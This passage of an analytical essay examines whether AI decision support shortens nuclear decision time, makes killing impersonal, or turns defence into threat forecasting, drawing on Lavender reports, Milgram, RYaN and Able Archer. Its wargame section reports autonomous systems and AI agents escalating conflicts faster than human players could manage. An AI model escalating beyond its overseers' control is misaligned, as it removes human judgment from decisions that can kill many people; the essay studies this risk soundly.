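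These are good reasons for caution, but the paper does not estimate how long the checking would take. Some of it would add no time, because the radars look for the missiles whether a person or a program read the satellite data. The time saved by the software disappears only if officers have to add new checks on it and those checks take as long as the software saved.

AI might help more by improving how the president uses the minutes he already has. Chambers and colleagues write that in the most urgent cases he would probably get his information by voice or video conference, without the kind of visual aids that officials use when a hurricane approaches. They reported in 2019 that the Air Force was leading work on a tool to provide them. Christopher Ford, who oversaw arms control at the State Department in 2020, describes a more ambitious use in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*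 (2026). He thinks that a president with a handful of minutes must now choose from a short menu of prepared plans. Software might let him ask for a change, such as sparing certain targets, and see roughly how it would affect the military result and the number of civilians killed. Ford grants that such a decision might still be worse than one made over days with many human advisers, but points out that a president facing incoming missiles would have neither. He is right to compare it with the decision a president could otherwise make in those minutes, though he admits that little is publicly known about the options a president would actually see.

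### Whether the president has to hurry

All of this applies only if the president wants to launch before the warheads land, and he can wait instead. Chambers and colleagues stress that he can take as long as he likes, and that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. Submarines and airborne bombers would survive, and losing a few of the missiles in silos would leave hundreds. He would therefore face severe pressure to launch only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed, which Chambers and colleagues consider extremely unlikely, or if he feared that he or his communications would not survive. A leader with less confidence in his second-strike forces would find this less reassuring.

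Time pressure may also keep a leader from launching. Critics usually imagine a president who launches because he had no time to discover a mistake. Chambers and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which a president who is short of time, and doubts both the assessment and the proposed strike, fails to order a strike that would have served him. Speed makes nuclear use more likely only if haste pushes leaders to launch more often than it makes them hesitate, and critics seldom argue that it does. Haste could plausibly have that effect when a leader believes he will lose his weapons unless he uses them, but this is much less likely when he doesn't.

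Chambers and colleagues say that officers correctly identified every past false missile warning before it reached a presidential decision, but that record offers less reassurance about wartime. In 1979 somebody loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced a false warning. Both alarms came in peacetime, when officers could ask why Moscow would attack that day. During a war, Moscow would have an obvious reason to attack, so that question would be less useful for spotting a false alarm. Chambers and colleagues themselves consider a misjudgement during a war a greater risk than a launch in response to nothing.

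### Time that armies make scarce

Amoroso and colleagues call the shortage of time in early warning inherent, because it results from the missiles' flight time. They contrast it with induced scarcity, which arises when commanders press people to keep up with their software. Under induced scarcity, an officer who could in principle have spent an hour on a target gets a minute because the list is long and his superiors want it finished.

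Their example is Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The evidence comes from investigations that the magazines +972 and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024, based on unnamed sources in the Israeli military. According to these sources, programs called Habsora ("the Gospel") and Lavender generated lists of potential targets for officers to approve or reject. One source said output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person Lavender had marked was male. A third complaint was that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

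The Israeli military disputed this account in 2024. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Amoroso and colleagues treat the reported practice as a breach of the duty to take precautions in attack, but that legal conclusion is only as strong as the testimony behind it. Ford finds the press reports often conflicting and says that he cannot judge them from outside. He adds that the system may have made its operators better at their work.

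Two accounts describe target collection becoming much faster, but their figures differ widely. Ford cites a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, who told *Time* magazine that a decade ago about 20 intelligence officers needed some 250 days to collect 200 to 250 targets, and that AI now does this in a week. That is roughly 36 times faster. In the other account, the rate rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, which is 730 times faster. The two accounts probably count different things, and neither comes with records that an outsider could check.

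Ford also cites a press report about Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for identifying targets. An operator could reportedly approve as many as 80 targets an hour with it, compared with 30 without it. That would cut the average time per approval from two minutes to 45 seconds, although 45 seconds with good software may be worth more than two minutes without it.

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026 so far provides very little evidence about whether AI leaves leaders less time to decide. The New Republic credits AI with "frictionless decapitation", meaning the strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader and many senior commanders, and argues that intelligence of this quality makes leaders readier to attack. This is the magazine's own interpretation, based on the success of the strikes. It does not report how many targets the software proposed, how long officers spent on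 each, or whether anyone had less time to decide than in earlier wars. A campaign can also look effortless because its planners prepared for years.

If the Gaza accounts are accurate, they show how an organisation may behave when software removes a bottleneck. Lavender apparently saved its users days of work on each list, and their superiors used that time for longer lists. This supports the critics, because nobody had to work at that pace to respond to an incoming missile.

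Targeting staff make thousands of similar decisions, so their superiors can reward volume and the staff can become bored. A president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons has no quota to meet and is unlikely to be bored. But a targeting officer can usually put a doubtful case aside until tomorrow, while a president who wants to launch his silo-based missiles before they are destroyed cannot wait. The comparison fits the staff below the president better. Analysts who search satellite images for signs of nuclear preparations do routine work in large quantities, and a commander could press them to match the speed of their software, as the Israeli officers reportedly were.

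Induced scarcity of time could also affect a leader in a crisis that unfolds over days. In October 1962, John F. Kennedy took six days from first seeing photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba to announcing a naval blockade. The Joint Chiefs and others pressed him to bomb the missiles instead, according to The New Republic. Missile flight times did not force him to decide sooner. A president whose staff could use AI to produce a complete strike plan within minutes might find it harder to justify six days of debate, or might use the same software to examine the blockade more thoroughly. Evidence from conventional targeting cannot show which is more likely.

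### When both sides speed up

The idea that competition uses up saved time comes from a theory of combat associated with John Boyd, an American fighter pilot. In Boyd's account, each side repeatedly observes the situation, orients itself, decides and acts, and the side that completes this cycle faster changes the situation before the other can respond. Suppose an army needs six hours to plan an attack on units that move every four, so its plans are always out of date. Software that cuts planning to two hours gives the army an advantage until the enemy uses its own software to start moving every hour. Both armies then decide faster without having any more time to think.

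SIPRI expects this kind of warfare to compress leaders' timelines and make misperception and overreaction more likely. Amoroso and colleagues believe the fear of falling behind already influences the main military powers' doctrines. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), records a related fear of "flash wars", in which interacting systems escalate a conflict before people can step in. These are reasonable arguments about incentives, but they don't measure how much time leaders have lost.

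RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports an early war game that explored this problem. The report's lead author, Yuna Huh Wong, explains the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominated its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. Every side had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed would lead to equally fast escalation.

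In RAND's wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong says the machines escalated in ways the human players had not expected and could not manage. The fighting in the game killed people, though the designers had wondered whether robots might just destroy one another without anybody much caring. The first deaths made the players take the conflict far more seriously. Players also signaled resolve to the adversary by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems, which affected the systems' speed. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

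The RAND game is now mainly of historical interest. It was an exploratory exercise about a conventional conflict, it predates the language models used in most recent simulations, and machines in a war game behave as the people running it assume they would. It also concerned systems that could act on their own, whereas a decision-support system leaves at least one pause in the cycle for a human. The game's result does not show how long that pause would be or how anyone would use it.

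A more recent test, *AI as Strategist*, had AI models make strategy in a small number of scenarios. The results suggested that AI agents could trade dozens of moves a day as they looked for an advantage. Even models that recognised the danger of escalation could slide into a spiral of move and countermove, and the paper warns that human decision-makers might end up as helpless observers. It describes its evidence as anecdotal. Like the separate experiments on how deadlines affect language models, it provides little evidence of how human leaders behave when time is short.

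Competition in conventional war could shorten the time for a nuclear decision, even though missiles fly no faster. Ford considers this a greater danger than AI inside nuclear command and control. Armed forces would presumably build their planning tools to win the conventional war, and that aim can conflict with avoiding nuclear escalation. If hurried staff let such a tool strike a target that also serves nuclear forces, the country under attack could conclude that it must use its nuclear weapons or lose them.

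Such strikes could also destroy the sensors used to check a warning. Chambers and colleagues expect American sensors to be working at reduced capacity in the kind of war in which Russia would be most likely to attempt a disarming first strike. If the radar has been destroyed, a president who waits until minute 17 will still have nothing to check the satellite's 0.85 against.

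## Impersonalisation: whether AI makes mass killing easier to order

A president whose only evidence is a satellite's score of 0.85 still has to weigh the harm his own missiles would do to the people they hit. Critics say AI makes those people easier to disregard and their deaths easier to blame on someone else. Such impersonalisation would lower the nuclear threshold in the strict sense.

Impersonalisation can mean physical distance from the victims, the representation of people as data, abstract language, or the sharing of responsibility between a person and a machine. Missiles and staff work had made nuclear planning impersonal decades before anyone proposed using AI in it, so critics have to show that AI makes it more impersonal.

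### Physical distance

The best-known experiments on distance are those the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man stronger and stronger electric shocks, up to 450 volts, whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram varied how close the actor was to the volunteer and ran each version with 40 volunteers.

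| Position of the man | Volunteers who went on to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In another room, pounding on the wall | 26 (65%) |
| In another room, with his voice audible | 25 (62.5%) |
| In the same room | 16 (40%) |
| In the same room, with the volunteer pressing his hand onto a metal plate | 12 (30%) |

Milgram's volunteers were roughly half as likely to obey when they were close to the man they were told to shock, but nearly a third still obeyed while holding his hand down. These figures should be treated with some caution, because Gina Perry and colleagues later found in Milgram's records that many volunteers had doubted the shocks were real, and that those who believed they were real were more likely to stop.

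Nuclear decisions have been at the remote end of this scale since the 1950s. A missile officer never sees the target, and the president is no closer to it. A decision-support system does not move either of them further from the victims, so it does not increase impersonalisation in this sense.

Seeing the victims doesn't guarantee restraint either. General Curtis LeMay organised the firebombing of Japanese cities in 1945. *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (Slovic and Lin, 2020) quotes his later defence of it, in which he said doubters could visit the burned-out houses and find a drill press in every wreck. He took this as proof that the families inside had been making munitions.

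### People as data

In *Algorithms and Decision-Making in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Garcia (2024) argues that algorithms dehumanise war by reducing people to data and patterns. She calls instructions to target and kill people "immoral codes" and expects them to cause unpredictable and unintended violence. Her argument is legal and ethical, and she wants international rules to prohibit killing without human oversight.

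Her description fits a program like Israel's Lavender, which reportedly marked individuals for officers to approve as targets. A nuclear war plan lists bases, headquarters and factories instead of individuals, and the people who live nearby appear as an estimate of deaths. As early as 1954, LeMay, by then head of Strategic Air Command, considered striking the Soviet Union first with 750 atomic bombs, which would have killed an estimated 60 million people.

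Slovic and Lin attribute planners' ability to live with such figures to psychic numbing, in which feeling fades as the number of victims grows. People feel a great deal about saving the first life but hardly notice the difference between saving 87 and 88, even though the 88th life is worth as much as the first if every life has equal value. Sometimes they feel less for a large group than for a small one, an effect called compassion collapse.

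A 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic tested part of this with charitable giving. People who had just earned five dollars could donate some of it to relieve hunger in Africa. Those who read about one hungry girl gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the effect of the girl's story.

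If feeling grew with the square root of the number of deaths, a hundred million deaths would feel 10,000 times as bad as one, although they are 100 million times as bad. The square root is only an illustration of what numbing might do in a nuclear war, as nobody has measured how feeling changes with deaths on that scale.

Slovic and Lin's best historical example comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time. He reports that the expected death toll of the American war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. Planners had replaced atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs against largely the same targets, plus a growing number of new ones, but nobody had decided that so many more people needed to die. If the felt badness of a death toll grows with its square root, a toll 13 times as high would have felt less than four times as bad.

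Numbing may not be the reason, though. An organisation that upgrades its weapons every few years without reviewing its targets would produce the same result even if everyone in it were horrified. Slovic and Lin plausibly apply laboratory findings to planners, but the historical record doesn't show whether the cause was numbness or bureaucratic habit.

Either way, all of this happened without AI. That supports one reply to the critics, which is that nuclear use was already so impersonal that software can't make it much more so. In the simple model, the leader's own moral cost made up 15 of the 80 points in the total cost of striking first. If AI removed all 15, his threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.65. But if decades of war plans had reduced those 15 points to 3, his threshold would already be 0.68, and AI could lower it only to 0.65.

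Leaders do not seem to be quite that numb. After a briefing on nuclear war in 1961, Kennedy remarked to his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race." He had heard about the victims only as estimates and was still horrified, so leaders may still feel a horror that AI could weaken.

*What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) provides the closest experimental evidence on missing information about victims. The researchers asked 464 Americans whether a pilot should bomb a farmhouse to kill an Islamic State fighter who made chemical weapons, if the strike would also kill a second person inside. When told the second person was an innocent farmer, 24.2 per cent said the pilot should strike, compared with 77.9 per cent when told the person was another Islamic State soldier.

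When the text said that nothing was known about him, 58.5 per cent were in favour. They also thought this unidentified person deserved to die more than any of the civilians described in other versions. Many people apparently assumed he was guilty. A 2020 repeat of the experiment found a similar pattern.

Danielson and colleagues did not use AI, and their participants answered an online questionnaire about one bystander. Their result still suggests how a display that shows people as unlabelled points or totals could make a strike more acceptable. The effect would probably be weaker for a city, because any president would know that civilians live there. It might be stronger for a remote missile base, where a planning tool could list "collateral casualties" without showing that families live there.

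### Abstract language

Military language obscured the victims of attacks long before computers could write it. Two weeks into the Kennedy administration, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara went to Strategic Air Command for his first briefing on the nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). According to The New York Review of Books, he learned that one of its thousands of targets was an air defence radar station in Albania, to be hit with a bomb roughly 300 times as large as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The commanding general said he hoped McNamara had no friends or relations in Albania. The target list described the site as a radar station, although the explosion would also have reached the people living around it.

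Large language models can now draft briefings on military options. A model trained on military documents would probably reproduce their euphemisms, and it could produce far more text than a human staff. But users could tell it to write plainly, for example "this option would kill 40,000 people", and have a new draft in seconds, whereas it is hard to change how thousands of officers write. It would take an experiment to find out whether either style alters a leader's choice, because people who know a euphemism well may understand exactly what it means.

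### Fisher's proposal

In 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and negotiator who had advised both sides during the Iran hostage crisis, proposed a remedy for leaders' distance from the killing they order. He began by imagining a president discussing nuclear war in the White House (Galchen, *Why Don't We Take Nuclear Weapons Seriously?*, 2025). In the passage, reproduced in Farber's *Roger Fisher in The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 1981* (2017), the president sits in a staff meeting and concludes, "On SIOP Plan One, the decision is affirmative."

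Fisher wanted to implant a capsule containing the launch code next to the heart of a volunteer, who would accompany the president everywhere and carry a butcher's knife. To fire nuclear weapons, the president would first have to kill the volunteer with his own hands. He would have to look at someone and realise what an innocent death is. Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were appalled. They said having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment and that he "might never push the button".

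In Fisher's proposal, the volunteer's death would add almost nothing to the total. If a president were ready to kill ten million people abroad but could not kill the man beside him, the number of deaths could not explain the difference. The proposal shows how much a decision to kill may depend on not having to face anyone. It does not show which kind of distance matters most, because it removes several at once. The victim is in the room, the president knows his name, nobody uses jargon, and the president does the killing himself. The closest thing to a test is Milgram's version with the metal plate, in which some people still obeyed.

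The Pentagon's objection is partly right. Reluctance to stab a colleague is to some extent squeamishness, which has little to do with whether a strike is justified. A gentle president might never be able to do it, and a ruthless one might not hesitate. The knife would also hinder retaliation as much as it would hinder a first strike, so an adversary might think it safe to attack.

But Fisher's friends assumed that the president's judgment in the staff meeting was sound. If Slovic and Lin are right, a calm discussion of tens of millions of deaths is already distorted because the people in the room feel so little about them. That makes it hard to use the president's indifference to those deaths as the standard for calling his reaction to one death a distortion.

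Fisher's remedy works much better against distance and jargon than against the belief that a competent authority has already decided. If software recommended the strike, the president would still have to kill the volunteer with the knife, and the volunteer would be just as real to him. But he could tell himself that the system had compared the options and that waiting would kill 50 million people. Killing the volunteer would then seem like the last unpleasant step in a calculation already made, and refusing might even feel selfish. The staff who had used the software to write the plan months earlier would never have met the volunteer.

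### Sharing responsibility with a machine

People often feel less responsible for an outcome when others share in producing it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In another of Milgram's experiments, the volunteer only read out the memory questions, while a second person, secretly working for Milgram, gave the shocks. Of 40 volunteers, 37 continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 when volunteers pressed the switch themselves.

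Nuclear forces have always divided the work of an attack among many people. Analysts estimate the danger, planners choose targets, and crews turn the launch keys, so each can regard the decision as someone else's. The American president is the exception because he alone has the authority to order a nuclear strike, though he can still feel that his advisers left him no choice.

AI could add most to this kind of impersonalisation. Unlike software, a human adviser who recommends a nuclear strike has a conscience, and may have second thoughts or resign. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders might try to shift blame onto a machine, and that people may mistake its output for an ethically considered judgment. A president could then believe that the program had weighed the morality of a strike when it had compared only military results.

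Rules written by people can have a similar effect. Renic (2026) warns in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that officials can treat the just war tradition, a set of moral standards for starting and fighting wars, as a mere checklist. Once they have completed it, they may feel the decision is no longer theirs.

Software might also make a leader feel more responsible. If he relied on a program instead of trusted advisers, he would have nobody to share the blame with afterwards, and there might be a log of exactly what he had seen and ignored. An experiment could help settle this by giving people the same case for a strike, either from a human adviser or from software, and measuring what they chose and how responsible they felt. Direct evidence of this kind is scarce, especially for senior leaders. Milgram's results cannot replace it, because his volunteers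 obeyed a man's orders. Evidence of automation bias cannot replace it either, because someone can follow a machine's advice and still feel entirely responsible.

### Anger and restraint

Stronger emotion may make a leader more willing to kill, though critics of impersonal war tend to assume the opposite. Slovic and Lin themselves write that intense anger and hatred accompany much of the mass killing in war. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* describes a similar pattern in public opinion. In one experiment, Israelis read about either a speech by Iranian leaders calling for Israel's destruction or conciliatory remarks. Reminding them of death increased support for a pre-emptive strike on Iran only among those who had read about the call for Israel's destruction.

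In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used war games to study how people react to the loss of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each playing an American planning cell. In every game, a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane, and the team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams were told that the plane was a drone, and three were told that it was a crewed aircraft whose four crew members had died.

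All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended a military strike, but none of the drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, random assignment would have put all three striking teams in the crewed group only once in 35 times. The drone teams joked about the loss, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." In the crewed-aircraft games, an army colonel announced that the gloves were off, and two teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

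The teams talked mostly about preventing further attacks and protecting America's reputation, and those that had lost a crew thought these aims justified a strike. Anger was not the main reason for the difference. A survey of 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike, found the same difference on average. The difference persisted even when the pilot survived.

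These games can be misleading as evidence about impersonalisation, because they tested what happens when one's own side loses a machine but no people, whereas impersonalisation concerns the enemy's dead. A decision-support system also does not remove pilots from their aircraft. The games do show that strong feelings about particular victims can make people more willing to use force, at least when the victims are from their own side.

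Drones may still make it easier to start a fight. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes that they make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. If drones doubled the number of crises and halved the chance that each one escalated, about as many crises would escalate as before. His evidence does not establish that the two effects are equal, and none of it concerns nuclear use.

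Renic rejects the hope that AI advice would restrain leaders. Leaders have started reckless wars out of revenge, fear and frustration, and software, which has none of these passions, might help them recognise a war they could not win. But he argues that it could also turn war into an engineering exercise, in which officials stop asking what the killing is for. His example is Vietnam, where American decision-makers relied on enemy body counts and other statistics that were often wrong or irrelevant, and where their seemingly dispassionate process did not restrain them.

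In the simple model, anger lowers the threshold for striking first and horror raises it. An angry leader may count the enemy's deaths as a benefit, while a horrified one sees them as a greater harm. Advice that calmed both feelings could therefore move the threshold either way. It would be most likely to help after an attack, when a leader wanted revenge, and most likely to do harm in a quiet planning meeting where horror was the only strong feeling. Neither Lin-Greenberg's games nor Renic's examples involved AI advice, so this remains a hypothesis.

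### Showing a leader the dead

Designers could also use AI to make the victims harder to ignore. Ford suggests that software could estimate the civilian deaths from a changed strike plan. It could also report how many of the dead would be children, or show photographs of the streets around a target. Designers could program it to weigh the hundred-millionth death as heavily as the first, whereas people tend to grow numb as the death toll rises.

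The leader reading the screen would still be subject to numbing. The charity experiment suggests that a large total might even weaken the effect of a single face. Slovic has also found that shocking images move people only briefly, and he said in a talk reported by The Psychologist that the feeling fades if people see nothing they can do. This fading may matter less for a president, who has only minutes to decide and can refuse to order the strike, than for planners who would see such images every week. Danielson and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because telling people that a bystander was innocent greatly reduced their support for bombing. But their participants had no reason to fear for their own lives.

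A president would have such a reason, and to avoid misleading him, a display would also have to show how many of his own citizens might die if he waited. If he had just been warned of an attack, that number could lead him to launch.

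## Threat prediction: from detecting an attack to forecasting one

How far a president should trust a warning of attack depends on the evidence for it. Radar operators may be tracking missiles in flight, or analysts may have seen the adversary moving launchers out of their garrisons. In other cases, a program may estimate a 70 per cent chance of an attack next month although nobody has seen anything unusual. Critics who say that AI turns defence into the prediction of threats fear that governments will come to act on forecasts as if they were sightings.

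### Detecting, inferring and forecasting

A second sensor can confirm within minutes that a missile is in flight. Sensors do fail, as in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite registered sunlight as American missiles, but whether missiles have been launched is still a fact that officers can try to establish.

Preparations for an attack are also at least partly visible. Submarines leave port, crews load bombs and leaders move to bunkers. But such acts have several possible explanations. Russia massed troops near Ukraine in spring 2021 and then withdrew some of them. It massed troops again that winter and invaded in February 2022.

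Intentions leave even less evidence, because the adversary's leader may not have decided yet or may change his mind. Even an attack can mislead observers about intentions. In June 2025 Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar in a way calculated to avoid casualties, and analysts who knew the context understood this as a sign that Iran wanted to stop. Software that counted missiles might have classified the attack as escalation.

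| | Missiles in flight | Preparations | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Heat and radar tracks | Movements, messages, alert levels | Statements, past behaviour, the balance of forces |
| Usual lead time | Minutes | Hours to weeks | Weeks to years |
| Innocent explanations | Sensor fault, test launch | Exercise, precaution, bluff | The leader is undecided or changes his mind |
| What a first strike could still destroy | Only weapons the adversary has held back | Missiles in garrison, bombers on the ground | The same, and weapons still being built |

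From left to right in the table, the evidence gets weaker and the military benefit of acting on it grows. A strike on the adversary's silos might destroy his missiles the day before he fires them, but after he fires them it would hit only empty silos. In the simple model of the decision, if striking early cut the expected retaliation from 50 to 20, the leader's threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, so he would need less certainty to strike when the evidence was also weaker.

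Early warning also gives leaders more options short of a strike. They can disperse their bombers, telephone the adversary or publish what they know, as the United States did with its intelligence on Russian plans in the weeks before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Whether a forecast makes a strike more likely depends partly on which of these responses their staff have prepared.

A pre-emptive strike responds to an attack that seems imminent, while a preventive strike responds to one feared later. Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption, though historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq was still years from having a bomb. Governments find pre-emption easier to justify. Forecasting software could blur the difference, because a score such as "90 per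 cent chance of attack within thirty days" makes a distant and uncertain danger look imminent.

### Reciprocal fear

The economist Thomas Schelling described the resulting danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. This fear can cause a war that neither side wants if striking first brings some advantage.

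An example with invented numbers shows how prediction could feed this fear. Two states are in a severe crisis, and each puts the chance that the other will attack at 50 per cent. State A disperses its missile launchers as a precaution. State B's software treats dispersal as three times as likely if A is planning an attack than if it isn't, so B's estimate rises to 75 per cent. B puts its bombers on alert. A's software raises its own estimate in the same way, and A starts loading warheads. B's software multiplies the odds by three again and reports 90 per cent, which is above the threshold of 80 per cent. B strikes, although neither side had planned to attack.

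B mistakenly counted the loading of warheads as fresh evidence of A's plans, when B's own alert had caused it. If A would have loaded them in response to that alert whatever it intended, the loading is not evidence of A's intentions, and B's estimate should have stayed at 75 per cent. To avoid this mistake, a program needs data on what its own side has done and how the adversary perceived it. Armed forces often keep such information in separate compartments.

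### RYaN, a Soviet forecasting machine

The Soviet Union began running a forecasting system of this sort more than forty years ago. The KGB, its main intelligence service, called it RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". American documents often call it VRYAN, adding a letter for "surprise". Much of the public information about RYaN's computer model comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The Board, which advised the White House, read hundreds of documents and interviewed American and British officials. Censors have removed parts of its report, including the sources of some claims about the model.

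According to the Board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and started using it in 1979. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model. The database held 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

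The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its experts thought the country would be safe from a first strike at 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The report also contains a claim, preceded by redacted text, that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. Yet the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had based any plans on the scores, and could not tell how much they influenced it.

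An attack triggered by such a score would really have been preventive, because a fall from 41 to 39 is not evidence that Washington is preparing to strike. The computer could roughly measure superiority, but KGB analysts had assumed before anyone ran the program that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. They had reason to doubt this, since the United States had held a far larger nuclear advantage in the late 1940s and 1950s without attacking.

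RYaN also included a worldwide search for preparations for war. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. Soviet agents reportedly had to watch how late the lights stayed on in Western defence ministries and whether officials had moved the original American Constitution to safety. Andropov wanted the first collection orders ready by November. Some officers felt that the haste produced badly conceived orders, and many of the KGB's specialists on the United States had serious reservations about Andropov's views.

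They collected the signs anyway, and Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later described how the London station's reports strengthened the fears in Moscow that had prompted the orders. Agents asked to look for signs of war will find some, because the signs can have ordinary explanations. An office window lit at night, for example, can mean an emergency meeting or routine cleaning.

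Bad data may have added to the alarm. NATO began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, and Warsaw Pact sources put their range at 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow. The Board gives the range as 1,800 kilometres, which is too short to reach Moscow. Nobody outside Russia knows whether the wrong figure went into the model, but if it did, even a perfect program would have exaggerated the threat.

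The Board conjectured that a numerical model particularly appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. A post-Soviet Russian statement collected by Probasco and colleagues expresses a similar hope for AI, crediting it with "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment".

### Able Archer and the dispute over 1983

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year the staff used new message formats and moved imaginary forces through rising stages of alert. Some American aircraft reportedly taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that gets government records declassified, found that features of the exercise matched RYaN's official indicators of a coming attack. Soviet planners also knew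 that an exercise could hide an invasion, because they had used one that way against Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Part of the Soviet air force went on alert. Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, described the alert in a 1989 memorandum that State Department historians printed with their *Editorial Note* on the episode. Fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' notice. Perroots estimated that this meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied everywhere. Another intelligence report, which reached him only after the exercise, said that another Soviet air army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

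When his commander asked whether to raise the real alert level in response, Perroots advised him to watch and wait. He later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known everything. An American alert would have given Soviet analysts another sign of attack, as in the example of the two states.

American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was propaganda. In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board rejected this conclusion. It believed that Soviet leaders had really feared war, that the assessments President Reagan received had understated the risk, and that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

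The historian Simon Miles thinks the danger is largely a myth. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) finds that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" during the exercise and that Warsaw Pact observers watched it calmly. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021), he argued that only the Eastern bloc's own archives, not American intelligence reports, can show what it feared. The Politburo records that historians have seen do not mention the exercise. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior Soviet commander, later said he had never thought war was imminent. Historians who take the scare more seriously reply that some records are still secret, and that Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was in hospital and may have discussed the matter at his bedside without leaving minutes.

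Miles's finding seems to conflict with the Board's statement that the computer model had been running since 1979, but Miles and the Board may be describing different parts of RYaN. The model could have been producing monthly scores while the network of agents who were to report indicators barely worked.

The National Security Archive (2018) accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch but sees ample evidence that the confrontation had raised the risk of war through miscalculation. This is currently the most defensible reading. The air force alert did happen, but the reason for it is uncertain. State Department historians also called the reason uncertain in their note. The department has since deleted that note and the Perroots memorandum from its official history (National Security Archive, 2025).

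In January 1984, Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, thought that Soviet leaders were not especially nervous about an immediate clash but were very nervous about the military balance five to ten years ahead. If he was right, they had the kind of fear that leads to preventive attack, and a computer tracking Soviet decline would encourage it.

Since nobody knows whether the Politburo paid much attention to the scores, RYaN is weak evidence that forecasting software pushes leaders towards war, but better evidence of how a frightened government builds such software. The episode also exposed a gap on the American side, where officials told the Board that they had been unable to match secret American operations with the Soviet activity that might have been a response to them. A program trained only on Soviet movements would have the same gap.

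### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a modern program far better than RYaN checks each week for preparations for a nuclear attack. It detects 99 per cent of real preparations and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of weeks without any. Suppose also that real preparations occur in one week in 10,000, or about once in 190 years. These numbers are invented and chosen to strongly favour the software.

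A million weeks would then contain 100 real cases, and the software would catch 99 of them. It would also raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other 999,900 weeks, or 9,999 times. So 99 of the 10,098 alarms would be true, just under 1 per cent. A false alarm would come about every two years.

When attacks are rare, an alarm from a system that is 99 per cent accurate can still be much more likely to be false than true. People easily overlook this and treat the system's accuracy as the probability that its alarm is true, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. A leader who made this mistake would put the chance of attack at 0.99, above his threshold of 0.8, when it was really 0.01.

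The alarm is still useful because it raises the chance of a real case from one in 10,000 to about one in 100, which justifies a closer look. A second alarm from an independent system of the same quality would make the chance about even. That is well short of 80 per cent, and two programs trained on the same data wouldn't be independent. For a single alarm to be 80 per cent reliable, false alarms would have to occur in only about one quiet week in 40,000, or once in nearly 800 years.

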